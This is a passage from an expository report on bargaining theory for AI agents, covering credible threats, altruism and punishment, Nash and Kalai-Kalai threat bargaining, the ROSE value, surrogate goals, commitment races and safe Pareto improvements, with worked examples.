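This affects the three designs differently. Two agents can run Tennenholtz's test without understanding the weights, by checking that their files are identical. But the same model can behave differently under different instructions, so the comparison would have to include the instructions. The design and sales agents would then fail the test, because they have different tasks. Proofs are even less promising. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do.

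Simulation doesn't require understanding either, which makes it the best of the three for opaque agents. However, the simulating agent needs a faithful copy of its partner, including any private instructions, and the copy must be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Few companies would give a competitor such a copy. At ε = 0.1, each decision would also take an average of nine extra runs of a large model.

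Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that people write and language models interpret. Prompts are easy to exchange and read, but the models responded imprecisely to instructions about α, so reading an agent's prompt is not enough to know what the agent will do.

An agent's actions may also differ from its program's output. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict describes two robots that each choose by pressing a button. Each can read the other's code, but unless something ensures that the code controls the robot's arm, the robot may press a different button from the one its code selects.

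A more practical approach is to keep the network out of the final decision. The design and sales agents could each use a language model for their own work but leave requests for computing time to a short program that both sides can read. The budget system would accept requests only from these programs, so neither model could get more time by bypassing its program. The two programs could be identical, which would make Tennenholtz's exact comparison workable despite the agents' different tasks. This approach suits decisions that a few lines of code can describe, such as how much of a budget to use, but not open-ended negotiation.

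## When a threat is credible and what it wins

A short program that freezes the budget whenever its partner takes too much makes a credible threat because it cannot choose to do otherwise. Most agents can still choose whether to carry out a threat, so an analyst judges their threats by starting from the last move and working backwards.

### Reasoning back from the last move

In the compute budget example, the sales agent threatened to freeze the budget unless the design agent held back, but a selfish sales agent with no penalty for backing down would not follow through. The design agent can predict this before it chooses. It expects 0 if it gives in and 1 if it refuses, so it refuses. A threat is credible only if carrying it out is the threatening agent's best option after the other agent refuses.

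The speaker's sincerity doesn't change this. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling points out that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats in earnest and changed their minds when the moment came. He adds that even a true statement of resolve may not be believed.

Concern for the other agent makes this threat harder to carry out, because the sales agent now weighs its partner's loss from the freeze as well as its own. The table assumes that both agents have the same α.

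| α | Sales agent's best alternative to freezing | Penalty for backing down that would make the threat credible | Design agent's loss if it refuses a binding threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Taking | More than 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | Taking or holding back | More than 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | Holding back | More than 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Holding back | More than 7 | 7 |

The last column shows the opposite effect. If the sales agent has bound itself to carry out its threat, a design agent that cares about it has more reason to give in, since refusing hurts them both. Concern therefore makes agents less vulnerable to purely verbal threats but more vulnerable to those backed by a commitment device.

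Caring about another agent's payoff also makes a new kind of threat possible. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. This could hardly work on someone who didn't care what happened to him. Suppose the sales agent says it will delete its own work, worth 4 points to it, unless the design agent hands over 1 point. A selfish design agent would ignore this. One that puts a positive weight α on the sales agent's points would lose 1 − α by handing over the point and 4α by letting the work be deleted, so it gives in if it believes the threat and its α is above 1/5.

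Schelling adds that the man is more likely to get his money if his eyes are bloodshot, because someone who looks irrational might carry out the threat. Backward reasoning depends on knowing what the other party wants, so a person who seems not to mind being hurt can make a credible threat that would not be credible from a sensible person.

### Agents that care too much to punish

Carrying out a threat may deter later offences, a benefit the discussion so far has left out. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver can, because the company has a reputation to maintain for the next accident. An agent with many similar dealings ahead of it can threaten more convincingly for the same reason.

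In an example with invented numbers, an agent that breaks an agreement gains 3 and its partner loses 6. The partner can then punish the offender, losing 1 more itself and reducing the offender's payoff by 4. Punishing also brings the partner future deterrence worth a fixed 2. If each agent gives the other's payoff a weight of α relative to its own, the partner counts its loss from punishing as 1 + 4α. It punishes only if that loss is less than 2, so the threat fails once α is above 1/4. Breaking the agreement has a net value of 3 − 6α to the offender, so the temptation disappears only when α reaches 1/2.

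| α | Temptation to break the agreement | Cost of punishing, against a benefit of 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Partner would punish, agreement holds |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2.33 | Partner would not punish, agreement fails |
| 1/2 | 0 | 3 | No temptation, agreement holds |

Selfish agents keep the agreement because an offender would gain 3 points and lose 4. Agents with α = 1/3 break it because they care enough about each other to forgive an offence, but not enough to behave well without the threat. If both break it, each ends up 3 points worse off than a selfish agent would be.

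This result depends heavily on the benefit being fixed at 2. Suppose punishing an offender also spares other agents a total of 2 points in future losses, and the punisher gives them the same weight α. The benefit rises to 2 + 2α, punishment is worthwhile up to α = 1/2, and the gap closes. But if deterrence works by denying the offender 1 point of later gains, the benefit is only 2 − α, and the threat already fails at α = 1/5. Whether concern weakens a threat therefore depends partly on whom the punisher would be protecting.

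A designer can also close the gap by having someone else punish. Schelling describes using an agent whose incentives differ from its principal's. In the illustration, an enforcement agent with α = 0 that lost 1 and gained 2 by punishing would always punish, however much the other two agents cared about each other.

### Altruism and punishment in economic theory

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, the economists Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued that altruists are easy to exploit and have trouble enforcing agreements, because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. Others may see an altruist as a "softy" and not take a threat to punish them seriously.

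Povey (2012), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, generalises the idea in a model, which he introduces with a story. People sit drinking beer in gardens that all meet in the middle of an island. One at a time, they finish a bottle and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A thrown bottle lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1. Avoiding the walk is worth between 0 and 1 to the drinker, and the value varies from case to case.

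If only one person ever moved, more altruism would always help, because that person would throw the bottle only if the walk saved was worth more than α. When many people move in turn, they can agree to throw all later bottles into the garden of anyone who has offended. Altruism then has three effects:

- Temptation: altruists have less desire to harm others in the first place.
- Willingness: altruists are more reluctant to punish.
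- Severity: punishment can hurt an altruist less. A fine spent on other people, for example, is partly a gift to people the offender cares about.

Povey proves that an island without litter becomes impossible as the level of altruism, α, approaches 1, however patient the people are, though it is possible again at exactly 1. A clean island always requires the least patience at some α strictly between 0 and 1, which is about 0.42 if the value of the walk is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

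For the same even spread, suppose that each later move counts half as much as the one before it. Povey's formulas for punishments of constant severity then imply that people can keep the island clean if α is between 0 and 0.6, but not if it is between 0.6 and 1. If people punished only when throwing the bottle suited them anyway, the threat would be enough at α = 0 but at no other value below 1. The rest of the range up to 0.6 requires harsher punishment, in which people sometimes throw bottles they would rather not throw. They do so because anyone who refuses to punish becomes the next target.

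Povey acknowledges that this last arrangement has a weakness, which is that once somebody has offended, everyone could gain by forgiving the offence and starting again. He assumes that the community resists doing so. A company that owned all the agents might find it hard to resist, since it would see only the damage from the punishment.

The result about high levels of altruism is also less alarming than it sounds, because very altruistic people cause little loss even when they expect no punishment. Someone with α = 0.9 who expects none throws the bottle only when avoiding the walk is worth more than 0.9. That happens one time in ten and lowers the total by 0.05 on average, so the expected loss is 0.005 per move. With selfish people who expected no punishment, it would be 0.5 per move. Bernheim and Stark likewise proved, for repeated games, that the outcome comes arbitrarily close to the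 best one as altruism becomes perfect. Intermediate levels of altruism are more worrying, because temptation is still considerable and punishment is already weak.

Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, find a similar dip in a one-round setting where group members contribute to a shared project and may punish those who gave little. Members punish out of resentment, not for future benefits, and altruism offsets the resentment. Over a middle range of altruism, each member gives just enough to avoid punishment, and that amount falls as the group becomes more forgiving.

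Suppose each unit contributed returns 0.3 to every member, and the model's measure of resentment is 0.5. Members with no altruism contribute 0.5 out of a possible 1. If each member gives the others' average payoff a weight of 0.2, contributions fall to 0.3. They return to 0.5 only when the weight reaches about 0.67.

Some evidence from people supports the model's main assumption. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. Among Russian adults, those who contributed more punished low contributors less. These results show that generous people punish less, but they don't show that groups of generous people cooperate less.

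The same paper reports evidence that people punish even when they gain no future benefit from it. In one experiment, players met only once and paid as much to punish as their target lost, so punishing could neither change later behaviour nor improve their relative position. Still, 60% of those who had cooperated punished defectors. A threat from such a person can be credible even if carrying it out would lower their material payoff. An estimate of α based on generous choices towards innocent partners would not capture this motive, which appears only after a partner has misbehaved.

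### When concern helps after all

Concern for others weakens both the temptation to defect and the punishment for defecting, so whether it helps cooperation depends on which falls faster. Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, compares the two in a repeated game where each player chooses how large a gift to send the other. If cooperation breaks down, both send only what their altruism makes worthwhile.

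Let δ again be the chance of another round. If a gift of size a reduces the giver's payoff by a², players can sustain the best gifts when δ is at least 1/(2 + α). This threshold falls steadily from 1/2 for selfish players towards 1/3 as α approaches 1, so more altruism always helps. If the gift instead reduces the giver's payoff by a⁴, the giver loses almost nothing on small gifts. Selfish players then need a δ of only 1/4, but players with α = 0.3 need about 0.37. Even without an agreement, these altruists' gifts bring 83% of the greatest possible gain, so they have little to lose if an agreement breaks down.

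For the same reason, they lose little if they can't sustain the best gifts. At δ = 0.3, selfish players can sustain the best gifts, while players with α = 0.3 can sustain only gifts about 5% smaller, which reduces their gain by less than half of one percent. A higher threshold for full cooperation therefore doesn't always mean a much worse result, so a designer should compare the payoffs as well as the thresholds.

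Nakao also mentions lending to small groups whose members are jointly responsible for repayment. A study of Thailand found lower repayment where social ties were closer, and a historian blamed the failure of German-style credit cooperatives in nineteenth-century Ireland partly on neighbours' reluctance to penalise one another. Both fit the theory, but neighbours with close ties might protect each other because they expect favours in return, not out of altruism.

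In the compute budget example, concern helps if the agents choose the right punishment. Two selfish agents can sustain restraint by threatening to take in every round after a violation. For α above 1/4, that threat fails the backward test because it is no longer an equilibrium of the one-round game for both agents to take, so each would want to abandon the punishment.

The agents can instead agree that whoever breaks the agreement must hold back while the other takes. With α = 1/2, this gives the offender 2.5 a round and the victim 5. Neither wants to deviate, because taking is the best reply to restraint and restraint is the best reply to taking. The victim doesn't want to forgive either, since mutual restraint would give it only 4.5. Restraint holds if

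4.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2.5δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/5, compared with 1/2 for selfish agents that revert to mutual taking.

| α | Punishment | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both take | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | Either | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | Offender holds back, victim takes | 1/5 |
| 2/3 or more | None needed | 0 |

The punishment can be temporary. At α = 1/2, one round of punishment followed by a return to mutual restraint is enough if δ is at least 1/4. But the agents need to agree about who offended. If each thinks the other did, both will take and get 1.5.

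With other payoffs, the simple threat can remain credible at every α where the agents need it. In the earlier example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, which becomes a Stag Hunt, both agents taking remains an equilibrium for every α below 1.

A contract avoids the willingness problem because a third party collects the fine. The severity problem remains when the offender pays the fine to a partner it cares about. At α = 1/2, the offender counts a fine of 3 as a loss of only 1.5. But concern again helps more than it harms, because it also reduces the temptation to take when the other holds back from 2 to 0.5, so the fine has to exceed only 1 instead of 2.

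The problem in the earlier illustration arose because carrying out the punishment left the punisher worse off. Agents that care about each other should first look for punishments that compensate the victim or that someone else can enforce.

### What a binding threat is worth in a negotiation

Conditional commitments can sustain many different deals, and the theorems about them don't determine which one agents will reach. If threats can be binding, each agent's ability to make them will presumably influence the terms. The mathematician John Nash showed how in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which threats play a role. His 1950 RAND report of the same title had already derived a solution in two ways, from general properties that a solution should have and from a model of the negotiation itself.

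In the simplest version, payoffs are in money and the players can pay each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe it in two stages:

1. Each player declares a threat, which it will carry out if they fail to agree. Together the threats would give the players d₁ and d₂.
2. The players agree to whatever gives the highest total, s, and share the gain over d₁ + d₂ equally.

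The first player ends up with d₁ plus half the gain, or

d₁ + (s − d₁ − d₂)/2 = s/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

The second player gets s/2 − (d₁ − d₂)/2. Since s is fixed, only the difference d₁ − d₂ matters when the players choose their threats. The first player wants it as large as possible and the second wants it as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game, where each player's gain is the other's loss.

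These threats don't have to pass the backward test, because the theory assumes that players can bind themselves to carry them out. Harsanyi and Selten (quoted in Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, 2011) called threats "variable" if each player can choose among several forms of retaliation and commit to one, and "fixed" if the situation determines what happens without an agreement.

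Kohlberg and Neyman use a small game to show how much this assumption changes. The first player can choose Up or Down, and the second Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without binding threats, the first player chooses Up, the second chooses Left, and they get 1 and 5 respectively. Down is always worse for the first player, so a threat to play it isn't credible. But if the first player can bind itself to that threat, the threatened payoffs are equal, and the players split the highest total, 6, equally. The first player then gets 3 instead of 1 without playing Down.

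A threat gains a player less if carrying it out would hurt that player more. If Down and Left gave the first player −1 instead of 0, the shares would be 2.5 and 3.5. An older solution by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley uses the amount each player can guarantee itself, calculated separately for each player, so it gives 3.5 and 2.5 in both versions. Kohlberg and Neyman prefer Nash's approach because it counts the damage a threat would do to the player making it.

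### Splitting a game into a shared part and a contest

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same solution by a simpler method. They write any two-player game as the sum of a shared part, in which both players get the same payoff, and a zero-sum part. If an outcome pays A to the first player and B to the second, the shared part gives each player (A + B)/2, and the zero-sum part gives (A − B)/2 to the first and (B − A)/2 to the second.

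In one example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, each gets half the customers there.

| First vendor, second vendor | Profits | Shared part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
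| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

Left to themselves, both go to the beach, which is the better choice for each whatever the other does. They make $300 and $100. The calculation of what they could get by agreement takes three steps:

1. Take the best outcome of the shared part. This is 340 each, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport.
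2. Solve the zero-sum part as a contest. The beach is better for the first vendor in both columns of the contest, since 260 is more than 40 and 100 is more than 20. The second vendor loses least by going to the beach too. The first vendor's advantage is therefore 100.
3. Add the two results. The first vendor gets 340 + 100 = 440 and the second gets 340 − 100 = 240.

To carry this out, the first vendor works alone at the beach, makes $600 and pays the second $160. Nash's two stages give the same answer. If talks fail, the vendors make $300 and $100. Agreement adds $280 to the total, and splitting that equally brings them to $440 and $240.

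The solution makes two main assumptions. The first is that payoffs are transferable, meaning that a dollar is worth the same to both vendors and they can pay each other. Without payments, the vendors could still agree to toss a coin for the beach. According to Kalai and Kalai, Nash's bargaining solution for fixed threats would then give them 420 and 140 on average, a total of 560 instead of 680. The second assumption is that agreements are binding. Otherwise the first vendor could keep the $600, or the second could take the payment and still drive to the beach.

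Two AI agents might meet both conditions if they have budgets in the same currency and an escrow service. Agents that measure success in different units don't yet meet the first. The solution also assumes that the players are indifferent to risk. Kalai and Kalai warn that even the solution to a zero-sum game can be inappropriate when the game is too complicated to compute, as in chess.

Kalai and Kalai mainly address an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair result. They offer the value as a natural choice among the many deals that binding contracts could support, not as a description of how people bargain. An agent can therefore use it to propose terms, but cannot be sure that its partner will reason the same way.

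Concern for the other side can make a threat hard to carry out, but once threats are binding, it doesn't reduce what they win. Suppose both vendors have α = 1/2. Each then gives half as much weight to the difference between their profits in the contest, but paying the other a dollar also feels like losing only 50 cents. The two changes cancel, so the vendors still end up with $440 and $240. The same holds for any shared α below 1.

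### Paying agents for the harm they could do

The vendors' threats are harmless because each vendor only threatens to go where it would have gone anyway. The same formula also rewards a player for having options whose only use is to hurt the other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous blogger Diffractor gives the example of a player who acquires an option that costs it nothing and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. In a two-player game, the formula gives the first player $500 for not using it.

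The compute budget example shows when such an option helps the agent that has it. With selfish agents, the basic game is symmetrical, so the solution is mutual restraint and 3 each. If only the sales agent can freeze the budget, the solution stays the same, because the freeze gives both agents −1 and the contest depends on the difference between their payoffs. If the sales agent redesigns the freeze to leave the design agent with −3 and itself with −1, the difference is 2. The sales agent's advantage in the contest is half of that, so the solution becomes 4 for the sales agent and 2 for the design agent. The redesign moves one point from the design agent to the sales agent without increasing their total.

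If both agents can do this, they face a new Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose either can give up 0.5 points for a weapon that, if talks failed, could take 2 points from the other agent at no further loss to its owner. A weapon shifts 1 point of the final division to its owner, unless the other agent has one too.

| | Sales agent builds nothing | Sales agent builds a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Design agent builds nothing | 3, 3 | 2, 3.5 |
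| Design agent builds a weapon | 3.5, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Building weapons is the better choice for each agent, whatever the other does. They agree on restraint in every case and never use the weapons, but each has wasted half a point on building them. An observer who counted only the threats carried out would miss this loss.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies this waste in a more general model. Two parties claim the same land and divide their resources between productive work and "guns", which can also stand for legal costs or lobbying. Spending on guns improves what a party could expect from a fight but leaves less to share. The parties then divide the land by a rule they know in advance.

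When the parties are alike, a rule that gives each an equal gain over its fighting payoff does worst for both. Nash's solution with payments also divides the gain equally. A party that arms gets the whole benefit of its stronger claim, but the resulting loss of surplus falls on both parties. Rules that depend less directly on the fighting payoffs lead to less arming. The ranking becomes unclear when the parties are very different or the disputed land matters little. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that social norms against threats, which can look like hypocrisy in a world where everyone arms, may save real resources.

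Diffractor traces the problem to Kalai and Kalai's assumption that gaining an extra option never lowers a player's value, which is one of the properties they use to derive their solution. In Chicken, a driver whose car came without a steering wheel, through no fault of their own, can expect others to swerve. If somebody fits a steering wheel, the others can reasonably demand that this driver sometimes swerve too, so the extra option lowers the driver's payoff. In Diffractor's view, we might make concessions to avoid harm from someone who had no alternative, but that doesn't mean we should make them to someone who chose to be dangerous.

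Kalai and Kalai justify the property by arguing that an arbitrator wants players to reveal all their options, since one of those options may raise the total payoff. Players will hide options that could count against them. A commenter on Diffractor's post adds that a driver with a steering wheel can still adopt the policy of going straight if talks fail, so the solution doesn't depend on an imaginary driver.

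It is also hard to remove the reward for threats without removing some rewards that seem fair. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one player can give up $1 to bring the other $3. Their solution has the second player pay the first $2, so each gains $1. The first player gets this gain because it could refuse to help, and the formula treats refusing to help the same as threatening harm. Distinguishing between them requires a rule about what each agent is allowed to do if there is no agreement, which the payoff table does not contain. A company that owns both agents can set such a rule by banning freezes and weapons before the agents negotiate.

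## Protecting agents against threats and hasty commitments

A ban on freezes and weapons works only if somebody can enforce it. An agent that deals with other companies' agents can't count on enforcement, so it needs a policy for responding to threats. Its designer has to consider how other agents will behave once they know the policy, and what happens if they ignore it.

### Giving in, refusing, and refusing some of the time

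Suppose both agents in the compute budget example are selfish and the sales agent can bind itself to carrying out its threat to freeze the budget. As before, the design agent gets 0 if it gives in, −1 if it refuses a binding threat and 1 if there is no binding threat.

The simplest policy is to give in whenever that has the higher expected payoff. Suppose the design agent thinks there is a probability r that the sales agent has really bound itself. Refusing is worth 1 − 2r on average, so the design agent gives in if r is above 1/2. This is the right choice for a single threat, but it encourages more threats. A sales agent that loses less than 4 points by binding itself gains by threatening, because it then gets 5 instead of 1.

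If the design agent never gives in, a sales agent that knows this gets −1 by threatening it and 1 by leaving it alone. This policy doesn't deter a sales agent that committed to its threat before learning of the policy, or that doesn't believe it. Suppose a fraction f of the agents it meets threaten regardless and carry out their threats. Refusing then gets the design agent 1 − 2f on average, and giving in gets it 0 if every partner exploits it, so refusing is better as long as f is below 1/2. If a freeze left the design agent with −9 instead of −1, f would have to be below 1/10.

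Refusing to give in to threats can also provoke retaliation, because threateners have a reason to punish agents for adopting a policy that makes threats less profitable (Baumann, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*).

Two agents that both refuse to give in to threats may still clash if they disagree about what counts as a threat. In Chicken, each can announce that it will not yield, whatever the other does, and each can see its own announcement as standing firm and the other's as a threat. They may also disagree in good faith about what is fair. Suppose they have to divide 10 points and get nothing if they fail to agree. If one thinks 5 each is fair, the other thinks it deserves 6, and neither gives in, both get 0.

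Refusing only some of the time reduces this loss. The agent that thinks 5 is fair can accept the 6–4 split with a probability just below 5/6. Its partner then expects slightly less than 5 from demanding 6, so the higher demand leaves it worse off than a fair split. The first agent still gets about 3.3 on average. Against the freeze, the design agent would have to give in slightly less than one time in three, so that the sales agent averages less than the 1 point it gets without a threat.

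Two other policies are to bargain by a rule that ignores threats and to redirect threats towards something harmless. The table compares all five.

| Policy | What it deters | If the other side doesn't respond to it | With a like-minded opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in when it is cheaper | Only threats that aren't believable | The design agent gives in and gets 0 | Each gains by committing first |
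| Never give in | Threats from agents that know and believe the policy | The freeze goes ahead and the design agent gets −1 | Each may treat the other's demand as a threat |
| Give in less than one time in three | The same threats | The design agent gets about −2/3 on average | Disagreements waste only part of the gain |
| Bargain by a rule that ignores threats | Acquiring weapons to improve one's share | The same as refusing | They may use different rules |
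| Redirect the threat | Nothing, but a threat that is carried out does less harm | The original threat remains | They may still clash, at a lower cost |

### The race to commit

An agent that gives in to whoever commits first gives its partner a reason to commit early. Both agents may then commit to taking before either has heard from the other. In the Chicken version of the compute budget (α = 1/2), they get 1.5 each if both take and 4.5 each if both hold back. If only one takes, it gets 5 and the other gets 2.5.

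Suppose two agents that both wait can then make a binding agreement to hold back. Let c be the probability that the sales agent is binding itself now, without the design agent seeing it. The design agent gets 5 − 3.5c on average if it binds itself too and 4.5 − 2c if it waits, so it should bind itself if c is below 1/3. In the only equilibrium where both agents follow the same strategy, each binds itself with probability 1/3. Both bind themselves and collide with probability 1/9, and each agent gets about 3.83 on average, compared with 4.5 if both had to wait.

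DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before they find out. They could avoid this with an escape clause, under which each AI drops its demand if the other has already made an incompatible one. But an AI might reject the clause because a rival that saw it might demand more.

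Racing to commit first also forces agents to bind themselves when they know least about each other. An agent can commit only in part instead of fixing its demand immediately, for example by handing the negotiation to a successor bound to treat both sides alike. It can also wait, which gives it time to think and develop better ways to commit, but its rival may commit first.

Another option is for the design agent to close an information channel, such as a trusted server that reports other agents' commitments. If the sales agent knows that the design agent won't hear of its commitment, it can't use the commitment to influence the design agent. In Chicken, though, the sales agent still expects to do better by taking if it thinks the design agent is more than 2/3 likely to hold back. Closing the channel is also risky, because the sales agent may have closed its own channel and committed anyway.

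A company that controls the platform can require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each agent can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. The company must also set a rule for what happens if neither withdraws, or each agent will try to hold out until the other does.

Theorists disagree about whether capable agents would race to commit first. If an agent accepted unfair demands only some of the time, as above, its rival would gain nothing by committing early. This works in simple cases such as dividing a sum, where the equal share is fairly clear. A general rule is much harder to state for agents that learn about each other gradually and can change how they make decisions. Even if such a rule exists, the first agents able to make strong commitments may not follow it.

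### Bargaining by a rule that ignores threats

The Kalai and Kalai value gave the sales agent 4 of the 6 points once it could impose a freeze that would leave the design agent with −3 and itself with −1. The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, is an attempt to remove this reward for being able to harm the other agent. Like the Kalai and Kalai value, it assumes that the agents can pay each other.

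The rule calculates the most each agent could gain by choosing its action first and then paying the other to respond in the way that maximizes their total. The payment has to match what the other could get by doing what is best for itself. If the sales agent takes, the design agent can get 1 by taking too. The total is 5 if the design agent holds back instead, so the sales agent can pay it 1 to do so and keep 4. If the sales agent holds back first, it can keep only 1. The most the sales agent could gain is therefore 4, and the same is true for the design agent.

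Each agent gets half the highest possible total, plus half the difference between its own figure and the other agent's, which here comes to 3 each. The freeze doesn't change these amounts if the sales agent would use it regardless of what the design agent did, because freezing leaves no surplus to collect.

However, the sales agent can gain from a conditional threat. Suppose it commits to taking if the design agent holds back and to freezing the budget if the design agent takes. Holding back is now the design agent's best response even without a payment, so the sales agent's figure rises from 4 to 5 and the shares become 3.5 and 2.5. A more destructive freeze that left the design agent with −103 would not change these shares under the ROSE value, but would move them to 54 and −48 under the Kalai and Kalai value. Some threats still bring a gain under the ROSE value, but the gain depends on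 what the threatener could win, not on how much damage it could do.

Larger groups need a more complicated version of the rule, because the most obvious extension can give an agent less than it could guarantee itself by acting alone. There is also no general argument that rational agents must use this rule, so two agents may use different rules. If the sales agent uses the Kalai and Kalai value and demands 4 while the design agent uses the ROSE value and demands 3, they ask for 7 points when only 6 are available.

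### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

Another approach is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what really matters. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016, and Baumann's 2017 post introduced the name. In Baumann's example, Alice wants to stay alive and comes to care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

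In the compute budget example, freezing the budget costs the sales agent 2 points compared with both agents taking. Suppose the design agent's builders make it treat the destruction of 2 of the sales agent's points, when used as a threat, as seriously as a freeze. These are the real payoffs to the two departments, with design first:

| | Threat to freeze the budget | Threat to destroy 2 of its own points |
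|---|---|---|
| Design agent gives in | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Design agent refuses and the threat is carried out | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |

The design agent gives in as often as before, so the sales agent is just as likely to get its way. The only change is that a failed negotiation no longer harms the design department. The surrogate goal is a deliberate weakness, like that of Schelling's householder, who would pay to stop a stranger from hurting himself. It is useful only if the agent would otherwise face worse threats.

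In this example, the sales agent has no reason to prefer the new threat, because it would lose the same amount by carrying out either one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests making the design agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. DiGiovanni suggests making it respond to a surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary threat that would be more damaging for the threatener to carry out. For instance, the design agent could treat the destruction of 1.8 points like a freeze that loses the sales agent 2. A larger gap between the two losses could make up for a threatener's doubt that the surrogate goal is real.

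A surrogate goal must be credible because a threatener acts on what it believes about the target. If Bob thinks that Alice's dislike of the sphere is a trick, he will threaten her life as before. Baumann thinks this leaves her no worse off than without the surrogate goal, because she still cares about her life and responds to such threats as she always did. Alice should announce the change before making it, since afterwards she has a reason to hide it. An AI system could have the surrogate goal from the start, and a threatener might be able to verify it by simulating the system.

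Baumann sets several other conditions. The surrogate goal should rarely matter outside threats, which is why the sphere has such an odd size. It must also be separate from the original goal. "Preventing murder" would fail, because a death threat would target both goals at once. A goal that can be violated to different degrees is safer than an all-or-nothing goal, because a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat to Alice's life.

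The change should also leave threats about as profitable as before. If they become less profitable, threateners have a reason to punish the change, and if they become more profitable, there will be more of them. This balance is hard to keep because the price of platinum may change and, as Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out, the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. Groups have a further problem if their members choose different surrogate goals. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to her life still puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere affects only her.

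### Improving the outcome without predicting it

It is often hard to tell whether a change to a game will help the players. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each, which depends on how they would play Chicken. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this difficulty because, however the original game would have gone, it leaves nobody worse off and may leave somebody better off. Surrogate goals are one example. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the general theory of safe Pareto improvements in 2022.

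Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves | Second driver concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second driver never concedes, because swerving is always better. The drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each 3 on average. But a driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 5, so if both are confident, both refuse the coin toss.

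Instead, they can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and let the slips determine what they do. If at least one writes "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first driver makes a payment out of the 8 points. The payment is 3 if only the second driver wrote "swerve", 5 if only the first did, and 4 if both did. If both write "dare", they draw lots, crashing five times in twelve and both swerving otherwise. These are the resulting payoffs:

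| | Second driver writes "dare" | Second driver writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| First driver writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First driver writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Leaving out the column where the second driver concedes, each payoff v in the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5. This doesn't change any best reply, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the drivers will write on their slips what they would otherwise have done. No payoff is lower than before, and most are higher. The drivers don't have to agree on who would have backed down or what would be fair.

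Such payments made safe improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove that an outside party can help by buying a contract whose value depends on what is written on the slips. With such a buyer, almost any game in which the players' total payoff isn't fixed has a safe improvement. The players still need to bind themselves to follow the slips. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

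### When agents would accept the improvement

An improvement that helps everyone once all adopt it may still fail if one agent refuses. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's, and slot 2 is the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0. Each assistant may insist on its own favourite slot because it thinks the other will probably give way, in which case there is no meeting.

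The assistants can add a renegotiation step to their programs. Each still makes its original demand. If the demands clash and both programs include the step, each proposes an improvement, such as slot 3, and they adopt it if the proposals match. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain beliefs, an assistant never expects to lose by adding the step. The main condition is that the assistant is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

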